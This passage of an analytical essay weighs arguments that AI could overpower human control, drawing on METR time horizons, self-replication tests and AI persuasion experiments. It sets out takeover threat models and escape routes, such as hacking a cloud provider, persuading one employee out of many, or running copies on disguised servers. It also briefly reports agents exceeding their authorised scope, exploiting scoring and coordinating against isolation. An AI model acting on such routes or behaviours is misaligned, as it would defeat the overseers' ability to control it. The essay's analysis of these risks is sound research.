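The International AI Safety Report, by a large international group of experts chaired by Bengio, has a longer list. Its first full edition, from January 2025, names nine capabilities that, in certain combinations, could help AI systems undermine human control. They are acting autonomously, scheming to evade oversight, understanding other minds, being aware of their own situation, persuading people, copying and adapting themselves without help, developing AI, offensive hacking and doing general research.

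In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues name conditions for danger instead of skills. To be dangerous, an AI must have intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the means to act on the world, such as an internet connection, a bank account or a robot. They claim that removing any one of the three averts most of the risk. This is why Bengio plans a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own.

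| Proposal | What an AI would need | How the items combine |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Six strategic skills | Self-improvement can supply the missing ones |
| Carlsmith | Advanced capability, agentic planning, strategic awareness | All three, but advanced capability needs only some set of powerful tasks |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Nine capabilities | Certain combinations |
| Bengio and colleagues | Intelligence, affordances, goal-directedness | All three |

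The lists by Bostrom, Carlsmith and the International AI Safety Report all include persuasion, some kind of research, and planning, though they use different names for planning. None of them lists general knowledge separately, although it is the advantage over humans that Hinton mentions most often. Knowledge would help with nearly all the listed abilities, but that claim also has to be defended.

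The conditions that Bengio and colleagues name are less independent than they look, so removing one averts most of the risk only if it stays removed. An AI with goals and enough intelligence may obtain affordances that nobody gave it. A person can also supply goals to a predictor that has none, by asking it which actions would bring down a rival's power grid and then carrying them out.

With named abilities, the control argument might run as follows:

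1. Some AI systems will surpass the people who control them at certain control-relevant capabilities, by enough to win a conflict.
2. Some of those systems will have goals that conflict with what people want, and will find or be given the means to act on them.
3. Therefore people will probably lose control of those systems.

This version doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, and each premise is easier to check. But Hinton's cases support it much less, because an adult is ahead of a five-year-old in so many abilities that the comparison can't show which ones would have been enough.

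Spelling out the steps also makes it easier to see where the argument might fail. Carlsmith split his version into six claims and estimated the probability of each, given the ones before it:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with his three properties by 2070: 65 percent.
- People have strong incentives to build them: 80 percent.
- Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40 percent.
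- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage: 65 percent.
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 percent.
- Such a loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

These probabilities multiply to about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, still well below Hinton's "probably". He stresses that the numbers are guesses, but a reader who disagrees with him can point to the step they think is wrong.

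### An argument that needs no general measure

A list doesn't explain why an AI that is good at one item should become good at the rest. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a possible explanation in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one. Because many people doubt that intelligence can be measured on one scale, he shows how to state the argument without assuming that it can.

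His version uses two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, because a system with somewhat more G than we have can build one with even more, and so on. H is any capacity we care about for other reasons, and it tends to rise when G rises. If such a pair exists and nothing gets in the way, G will grow rapidly and H will grow with it.

Suppose G is skill at AI research and H is skill at persuasion. Then we only need to compare systems on each skill separately. We don't have to weigh the two skills against each other or decide which system is more intelligent overall.

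The weak point is the link between G and H. It is more likely to hold in Epoch AI's "deep" world, where one ability governs many others, than in its "contingent" one. In a contingent world, an AI could become brilliant at AI research without becoming more persuasive, unless it or its developers also worked on persuasion. A brilliant AI researcher could do that work, which is why Bostrom put self-improvement on his list. But some skills may need practice on real people, and the AI could not speed up that practice beyond the rate at which people respond.

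Chalmers's argument also leaves open whether AI systems would use their abilities against us. At most, it shows that AI could become extremely good at many things.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

A list of abilities needs a rule for combining them, and whether an AI with uneven abilities passes may depend on the rule. For example, an AI might have the scores below, on a scale where 50 is the level of the people guarding it.

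| Ability | Score |
|---|---|
| Hacking | 95 |
| Awareness of its own situation | 80 |
| Persuasion | 75 |
| Long-range planning | 30 |

Under a threshold rule, the AI can escape control only if every ability on the list reaches a certain level. If that level is 60, this AI can't escape because its planning score is too low. Raising its hacking score to 100 wouldn't change that, but raising its planning score to 60 would. Anyone who accepts this rule should therefore watch the AI's weakest ability.

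A trade-off rule lets strengths make up for weaknesses. With equal weights, the AI's average is 70, which is above 60, so it passes. But the result depends on the weights. If planning has weight w and the other three abilities share the rest equally, the average is about 83.3 − 53.3w, which falls below 60 once planning gets more than about 44 percent of the weight. Someone who thinks that escaping control depends mostly on planning would therefore reach the same result as the threshold rule, that this AI does not pass.

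Both rules are too simple. The trade-off rule implies that enough hacking skill could make up for a total inability to plan, which is hard to believe of anything that has to outlast its opponents. The threshold rule leaves out ways to work around a weakness. An AI that plans badly could follow a plan that a criminal or another AI wrote, just as a person who can't drive can take a taxi.

It may be more realistic to think of several routes by which an AI could escape human control, each with its own requirements. One route might be to break into a cloud company and run a copy there, which takes hacking of at least 90 and awareness of at least 70. Another might be to win over an employee slowly, which takes persuasion of at least 70 and planning of at least 60. The AI in the table meets the requirements for the first route but not the second. This is close to Carlsmith's "some set of tasks"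 and the International AI Safety Report's "certain combinations". Having several routes also puts defenders at a disadvantage, because they have to block all of them.

Whether a general factor makes loss of control more or less likely depends on whether an AI needs every ability on the list or only one. Suppose that each of four abilities has an 80 percent chance of passing its threshold by some date. If the AI needs all four and they develop independently, the chance that it has them is 0.8 to the fourth power, or 41 percent. If one underlying ability drives all four so that they pass together, the chance rises to 80 percent. If any one of the four is enough, independent development gives a chance of 99.8 percent, because the AI would fall short only if all four did. A common factor lowers that to 80 percent. Uneven abilities therefore reduce the risk if the AI needs all four, and increase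 it if one is enough.

The right rule probably depends on which kind of control is meant. Escaping a test environment may take little more than hacking and a few steps of planning. An AI takeover in Christiano's sense, where people who tried to stop it would fail, would require the AI to keep what it had gained while governments and companies tried to shut it down. That could take months, and planning would matter much more. The AI in the table might break out of one company's systems but not know what to do a few days later.

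## Planning, autonomy and persuasion measured against people

The escape example used invented scores, but researchers have measured planning, autonomy and persuasion, three of the abilities on the lists. The strongest AI systems beat every human expert tested at one kind of persuasion but fall short of ordinary employees at some kinds of planning. The main tests of autonomy don't compare AI systems with people.

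### What a time horizon measures

To take power from people and keep it, an AI would have to follow a plan for weeks or months. It would have to choose its own steps, notice when one had failed and change course while people worked against it. No published test comes close to measuring that. The best-known measure of how well AI handles long work is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, put the 50 percent horizon of o3, then a leading model, at about 110 minutes.

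METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do a task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task in the collection and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

success rate = S(b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

- t is how long the task takes a skilled person.
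- h is the AI's 50 percent time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and S gives one half.
- b is the steepness of the curve, or how much each halving of the task's length helps.

Suppose an AI has a 50 percent horizon of eight hours and b is 0.7. Halving eight hours twice gives two hours, so the input to S for a two-hour task is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. The success rate is then 80 percent, so the AI's 80 percent horizon is two hours. On the same curve, its 99 percent horizon would be about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

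The success rate that matters for control depends on what happens when the AI fails. If an AI can try something three times without anyone noticing, and each try has an independent 50 percent chance of success, it succeeds at least once 87.5 percent of the time. But if a plan has five stages and one failure alerts the operators, an AI that succeeds at each stage 80 percent of the time completes the plan only 33 percent of the time, and at 50 percent per stage this falls to 3 percent. An AI trying to stay hidden is usually closer to the second case.

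Retrying also helps only when failure is due to chance, and many AI failures aren't. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A hundred more attempts at a task it always fails would probably not help. But an AI that could tell which tasks it always gets right would be far more dependable than its 50 percent horizon suggests, if a plan could be made from only those tasks.

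### The people behind the measure

METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity who have about five years of experience on average. They start without background knowledge of the task, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be faster.

The horizon therefore measures how hard a task is in human working hours, not how long the AI spends on it, which is usually several times shorter. It doesn't show that the AI beats the person, because METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. Suppose six people try a 16-hour task. An AI that succeeds half the time matches the group if three of them finish and does worse than every one of them if all six finish, but its horizon is the same in both cases.

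METR's reviewers also look for runs in which an agent got its score by exploiting the scoring, and correct the result. This is right for measuring software skill, but it removes some evidence relevant to the control argument, because finding unintended ways past rules would be a large part of escaping.

### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, METR can tell that its 50 percent point lies beyond them, but not how far.

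METR's current collection has few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or longer, up from 14 of 170 in the previous collection (METR, 2026). The lengths of these tasks are also uncertain, since few people do each one and some lengths are only experts' estimates. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this noise might lower the strongest models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but it couldn't rule out a reduction of 60 percent or none. It estimated that the correction might raise the 80 percent horizons by about 20 percent, with similar uncertainty.

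Even when time horizons are accurate, doublings don't all represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks with a model that lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time. Tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, and after that difficulty rises steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis's preference for counting doublings rather than minutes looks better for long tasks than for short ones.

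Horizons have been doubling about every four months. A working month is about 167 hours, a little under three and a half doublings from 16 hours, so on that trend an AI would reach month-long tasks in a little over a year. But the trend is for tasks with clear instructions and a result that a computer can mark, and a takeover would not have clear instructions or a result of that kind.

### Planning without a marking scheme

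Time horizons vary widely with the kind of work. METR (2026) noted in January that they were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. These gaps may have narrowed since, but they show that a model's horizon for software is a poor guide to its horizon for other activities.

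METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and covers longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays the findings from MIT Technology Review. Progress continued at an exponential pace on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

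Designing a useful test is closer to planning a takeover than fixing a program is, because the test designer, like the takeover planner, has to decide what is worth doing before anyone can say whether it worked. This also makes reinforcement learning hard to apply to such decisions.

Results from real workplaces also fall short of the chart. OpenAI said in November that its agents now complete, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 percent in March, according to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). So the agents' 50 percent horizon on this work was no longer than about four hours, and perhaps less than two, while the best models had already become too capable for METR's task collection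 to measure well. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

The technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete. He adds that, at an 80 percent success rate, the horizon OpenAI sees in its own work grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predict. He is right that clean tasks make the models look more capable than they are in real work. But employees choose which tasks to give an agent, and OpenAI points out that their choices may change as the models improve. If they assign harder tasks each month, progress will look slower than it is.

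Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, avoids part of this problem by giving six models the same tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on Epoch's capabilities index. This is one small employer's judgement, but it directly compares AI with people who do the job, and the models fell short within weeks of proving new results in physics.

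### Planning as one ability among several

A time horizon reflects planning together with everything else a software task requires. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, try to measure these abilities separately. They assembled 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks and had two AI models rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities, on a 0 to 5 scale like ADeLe's. They dropped two abilities on which the raters couldn't agree and merged the other 16 into eight, including action planning and social cognition (working out what other people think and want).

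Across the six AI systems profiled this way, performance varied more between abilities than between developers. So the strong and weak areas are largely shared across the industry, a kind of pattern that a general factor does not capture.

Only a small minority of people could meet a level 5 demand on their scale, and no question reaches that level on any of the eight abilities. Planning matters in 94 percent of the questions, but more than half of those need it only at level 1, which most adults would manage, and hardly any need it above level 3. A planning score on this battery is therefore some evidence of how well a system can schedule a delivery, but very little evidence of whether it could outmanoeuvre a government. No people took the test. Prunty and colleagues used rough ideas about how many people have each level of ability when they wrote the scale, but they don't claim that the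 levels match the real population.

Their formula for combining abilities is useful for the control argument in its own right, because it covers both the threshold rule and the trade-off rule. For each ability that a question needs, they take the margin m, which is the system's ability minus the demand. Leaving out a constant, the chance of success is S(z), where

z = −(1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τm))

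When τ is close to zero, z is the ordinary average of the margins, so strengths fully make up for weaknesses. When τ is very large, z is the smallest margin, so only the weakest ability counts. Suppose an AI's escape plan needs both persuasion, where its margin is +2, and planning, where its margin is −2. The plan has a 50 percent chance of success when τ is near zero, 16 percent when τ is 2, and 12 percent when τ is very large. Even moderate dependence between the two abilities brings the result close to the threshold rule.

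Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six fields, from warehouses to programming, to divide 100 points among the abilities their work requires. Security staff might know which abilities an AI would need to escape human control, so a similar survey of them would give the control argument better weights than it has now.

### Autonomy and self-replication

The control argument requires an AI that can work without people telling it what to do next and can keep running when its operators want to stop it. The second ability probably involves the AI copying itself to computers that the operators don't control.

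In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests of self-replication. It covers four abilities: getting money and computing power, getting hold of the model's own weights, starting a copy on another machine, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The institute tried five models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 groups, but in only nine when counting just the hardest task in each group. Models struggled to pass the identity checks that companies run on new customers and to set up copies that would last.

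In a December 2025 report on trends, the institute said that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, but that an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests are simplified, and passing them one at a time is easier than completing every step in order. If an attempt needed all four parts, each with an independent 60 percent chance of success, it would succeed 13 percent of the time. If an identity check stopped the AI every time, the attempt would always fail, however well the AI did on the other three parts.

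Those results are old for this field. The models of November 2026 are much better at software than Claude 3.7 Sonnet was, so they would very likely score higher on the same tasks. But the pass rates don't show whether they could also get past the obstacles that the tests leave out.

An AI's ability to copy itself is better measured against the people who look for the copies and delete them than against human skill at the same task, since no person can copy herself onto a rented server. Suppose each copy makes one new copy a week on average. If defenders delete a copy after five days on average, each copy leaves about 0.7 successors and the copies die out. If defenders need ten days, each copy leaves about 1.4 and the number grows. The AI is the same in both cases, so a test that measures only the AI can't distinguish them.

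In 2026, AI agents from several developers acted outside the scope that people had authorised. However, an agent that does this during a test still has to withstand its developers' response.

Agents already work for long stretches inside AI companies. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work as one agent workday, and its researchers went from using 0.5 agent workdays per person per day to using 5.7. By mid-October, more than two thirds of them ran at least four agents at once. But people still choose the work. According to OpenAI's specialists, the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people. Its researchers think they are still better than the agents at picking ideas worth testing, though one was not at all sure this would last.

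Anthropic's researchers describe their work similarly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they told METR that the work advanced mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that these would soon matter more. METR's study of the company found that its models were improving about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of it.

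An AI running on its own would also have to cover its running costs. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. If that bought the 5.7 agent workdays, one agent working around the clock would cost roughly $1,300 a day. An AI running a copy of itself on stolen or rented machines might pay less, but it would still need a steady source of money or computing power, which is why the institute's list includes both.

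A company can also lose control of an AI system that never leaves the company's computers. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's members, or 30 percent of its computing power. People who value a system that much will hesitate to switch it off, even when they are technically able to.

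### Persuasion against experts

The control argument requires an AI that can persuade particular people to do particular things. It might have to get an engineer to approve an unusual request or a minister to drop an investigation, without either wanting to reverse the decision as soon as the conversation ends.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June and since extended with a follow-up, is the strongest test so far. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a non-political control chat, and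 didn't tell them whether the persuader was human.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The selected laypeople were online workers who had placed in the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinal of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

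| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The effect is the change in agreement compared with the control chat. The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the same experiment, which gives a gap of 6.0 points before coaching. The debaters' coaching was eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

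Because group averages could mask a few exceptional persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders.

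In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Participants who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

### Where the lead comes from

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and sent them in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its estimated lead over the debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way. The AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive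 effect.

The AI seems to persuade better than people by supplying more arguments, not through special insight into the person it is talking to. Accuracy mattered little, since the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether it had (a correlation of 0.05).

This weakens the result's support for the control argument in one respect. An organisation worried about its AI persuading staff could limit how much the AI writes and how quickly, which on this evidence would remove its advantage over a skilled person. It also suggests that newer models may not gain much. A typical adult needs more than seven minutes of a 14-minute conversation to read six replies of 294 words, and a model can't gain an advantage by writing more than people will read, though it could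 still gain one in some other way. In the policy experiments, the researchers told the AI to rely on information, so the results provide little evidence about what it could do with flattery, threats or a long friendship.

### Whether it would work on an overseer

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, and 2,782 rated the policies again, mostly ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. The AI was still ahead, but only by 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

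Lasting influence over officials would need far more than this. An AI trying to keep a government friendly for years would have to talk to its officials many times, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or wear off.

But persuasion that fades over months may help an AI escape as much as permanent persuasion would, because some decisions take only a moment. An engineer who grants a system access to a network on Tuesday has still granted it, even if she regrets it on Friday. Fading persuasion would be less useful than permanent persuasion for an AI takeover in Christiano's sense, because people would go on resisting.

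An overseer also differs from the people in the experiments, who were online volunteers talking to a stranger about policies that most of them had no power over, with at most £1 at stake. An overseer would have training, colleagues and a reason to be suspicious. The experiments provide slight evidence that knowledge helps, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But the lead was large in both groups, and both knew far less than a specialist does.

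These results don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Giving away 21 pence more of a bonus is a real but small cost, and the money goes to a cause most people approve of.

Institutions also make decisions in ways that protect them from a single persuasive speaker. Suppose an AI has a 48 percent chance of persuading each opponent, as in the experiments, and faces a committee of five who all start out opposed and don't talk to one another. It would succeed 46 percent of the time if it needed a majority, but about 2.5 percent of the time if it needed all five. Real committee members do talk, which could help the AI if the first person it persuades wins over the rest, or hurt it if one member spots the trick.

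### The three abilities side by side

| Ability | Human comparison | Where the strongest systems stand | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Skilled professionals new to the task; employees at a research organisation | Past 16 hours on clear software tasks; below employee standard on real work | Opponents, unclear goals, plans lasting months |
| Autonomy | None | 60 percent on simplified self-replication tasks in 2025; unlikely to succeed in real conditions | Defenders, identity checks, doing all the parts in sequence |
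| Persuasion | Champion debaters and professional canvassers | Above every expert tested, in short text conversations | Trained overseers, high stakes, lasting effects |

Of the three, AI is clearly above expert level only in persuasion, and the experts it was compared with were debaters and fundraisers, not negotiators or politicians. How well AI plans depends on the task. When the work has a clear right answer, the best models can do much of what takes a skilled person days, but they are worse than professionals at deciding what is worth doing. The evidence on autonomy is the weakest because the tests are the oldest and their results can't be compared with people's.

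The tests also differ in how closely they resemble the abilities they are meant to measure. Changing someone's mind about a policy in a chat is the same kind of activity as changing an engineer's mind about an access request. A self-replication task is one step of a real escape under easier conditions. Fixing a program that will be marked by an automatic check has much less in common with running a campaign against people who fight back, so the impressive time horizons on such tasks are the weakest guide to the ability they seem to measure.

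If an escape requires every ability at once, then AI is currently held back by its judgement about what to do, and its skill at persuasion adds little. If abilities can substitute for one another, persuasion matters more than its place in the table suggests, because an AI can use it to get people to supply the abilities it lacks. A person it had persuaded would bring a bank account, an identity that passes any check and human judgement about what to do next. In experiments so far, an AI has talked strangers into small donations. A closer test would set it against staff who can refuse it something important, who expect some of that month's requests to come from an AI, and who can ask a colleague before they answer.

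## Whether one AI is compared with one person or many AIs with humanity

Whether an AI is better than people at something can depend on how many people it faces and how they work together. For example, an employee who can ask a colleague about an AI's strange request is harder to fool than one who has to decide alone.

Suppose an AI scores 85 in mathematics, planning and persuasion, while an average adult scores 60 in each. The AI dominates the adult because it scores higher in every subject. Suppose also that three specialists each score 90 in a different subject and 50 in the other two. The AI is incomparable with each specialist, because it scores lower in one subject and higher in the other two. If the specialists form a committee and give each task to the member who is best at it, the committee scores 90 in every subject and dominates the AI.

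Hinton's evidence usually compares AI with a single person. He says that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person, which is true, but they learned most of it from text that people wrote, and humanity as a whole still knows most of what they know. His comparison of an adult with a five-year-old is also between individuals, whereas people have power over gorillas collectively, and a lone person in a forest does not.

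Larger groups aren't stronger in every contest. A research institute can rely on its best member, but an intruder can look for the weakest one. If an AI has a 1 percent chance of persuading any given employee to let it out, and needs to persuade only one, it has an 87 percent chance of success in a company of 200. The same company might easily beat the AI at solving problems.

The control argument needs the comparator to be whoever would have to keep control, and that varies with what people could lose.

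| Who has to keep control | What they could lose | How the best AI systems compare |
|---|---|---|
| An average adult | Decisions about their own money or health | Ahead on most tests |
| A leading expert | A specialist judgement, such as a diagnosis | Ahead in some subjects, behind in deciding what is worth doing |
| A committee of experts | The power to approve or refuse a risky system | Ahead in breadth of knowledge, with little evidence on the rest |
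| A large institution | Containment of an AI on its own computers | No overall measurement, though some systems have escaped tests |
| Humanity | The ability to set its own goals and reach them | No measurement |

Hinton's conclusion is about the last row, and most of the evidence is about the first two.

### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein and colleagues, June 2026) compares AGI with the median person but superintelligence with large groups. To count as superintelligent, a system must be able to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so about ten or more times faster, in virtually every field.

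They give the experts only the technology available in 2010. Without a fixed date, the human standard would keep rising, because people could match any superintelligence by first building one and then asking it for the answer. They also considered calling a system superintelligent once a large group of people could add nothing to its work. They decided against this, partly because it makes people sound obsolete, even though someone would still have to use the system to produce anything that people find worthwhile.

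A group of 20,000 people working for ten years puts in 200,000 working years, and the AI has to beat the group's result in about one year. METR can't reliably measure AI on tasks that take one person longer than 16 hours. So "AI already exceeds people" may be a fair summary of how AI compares with an average adult on tests, but no published result shows that AI exceeds a group like this.

Some AI results in software might impress even a large team. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and others that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. But their definition excludes systems that are superhuman in only one field, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

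For the control argument, this bar is too high in that governments and companies are far from well coordinated, and an AI wouldn't need to beat them at virtually everything. It is too low in that they have the technology of their own day, including other AI systems, and can fight back, unlike a research problem. An AI that met the definition would make premise 1 true on almost any reading, but people could also lose control to an AI that didn't meet it.

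The definition also treats millions of running copies of a model as one system. A model no better than a good employee could therefore count as part of a superintelligence if enough copies worked well together.

### Winning by numbers and speed

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly confining everyone. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he asks who would win, leaving aside whether AI systems would want to do this.

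He imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. He assumes 10^30 arithmetic operations for training and 10^14 per second for running one copy, so the computing used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years) or 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money to rent more machines and research how to run more copies on each machine.

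Hinton has since co-authored a paper with a similar calculation, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the computing power that OpenAI already uses to run its models, which can produce about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so the paper counts that as a researcher's day of work. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The paper allows for an error of a factor of ten either way.

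Chan and colleagues assume here that an AI with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's models. Their method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), which also gives an estimate of tens of millions of workers, but only for the narrow set of tasks that AI could already do.

Speed adds to the advantage of numbers. A million copies that each work ten times as fast as a person do the work of ten million people if the work divides neatly, but most work doesn't. For example, a project that would take one person 1,000 days might include 950 days of work that others could share, 40 days of steps that must follow one another, and 10 days of waiting for deliveries and signatures.

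- Fifty people share the 950 days and need 19, plus 40 and 10, which makes 69 days.
- A million copies at ten times human speed finish the shared work almost at once. They need 4 days for the steps in sequence and 10 for the waiting, which makes 14 days.

The copies have 200,000 times as much labour as the fifty people but finish only about five times sooner. Being five times faster than an opponent could still decide a conflict. How much an AI workforce gains from its size, though, depends heavily on the task. Searching a million programs for security holes can be split almost perfectly among copies, as can talking to 200 employees at once, but a campaign in which each move depends on the opponent's last one is much harder to split.

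### What the copies would need

Karnofsky's argument requires each copy to have few serious gaps, though no copy has to be better than a person. Copying a model produces more of the work it can already do but doesn't fill its gaps. If a model can't tell which of its ideas are worth pursuing, a million copies will pursue many bad ones. Relatedly, Chan and colleagues write that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

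Copies may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 copies solves it is 99.997 percent. If they all fail for the same reason, the chance stays at 10 percent. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that agents built on one model may fail together, though they found little evidence yet from systems in use. Shared failures would help people resist a takeover if a defence that stopped one copy stopped them all. But they would hurt people who relied on the same model to watch the copies, since it could miss whatever the copies missed.

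The copies would have to share a goal, which Karnofsky openly assumes. His premise is that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. But identical copies can have different aims, as when one negotiating for a buyer works against one negotiating for the seller. Whether they would drop these jobs for a common cause depends on the goals that training gave them all, and nobody can yet determine those goals by inspecting a model.

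Coordination seems easier for AIs than agreement about aims. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation shared information on a makeshift message board. But they were all built by one company and working on the same evaluation. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky guessed that getting AIs at different companies to coordinate would be one of the main obstacles to a takeover. He still thought people would be in great trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

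This matters for his answer to a common objection, that if many companies and governments have AI, no single system could overpower the rest. He replied in 2022 that the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. That is right only if the AIs are all on one side. If 5 percent of 20 million copies turned against people, one million copies would face the other 19 million as well as humanity. In the 2025 interview he himself raised the possibility that responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. AIs attempting a takeover should therefore be compared with humanity together with whatever AI still works for it, and his argument depends mostly on the assumption that the AIs share an aim.

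Finally, copies need computers to run on. The figure of 20 million researchers is based on all the computing power with which OpenAI serves its customers, who would notice if the service stopped. Using one percent of it might escape notice and, on the same arithmetic, would support 200,000 researchers, still far more than any AI company employs. Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to unplug servers helps them. But he expects that a large population of AIs would get around this by recruiting human allies to rent property for them, or by making a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. One safe site would let them expand. This is plausible for copies with broad human ability, but much less so for copies with today's weaknesses in planning.

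### Handing over decisions

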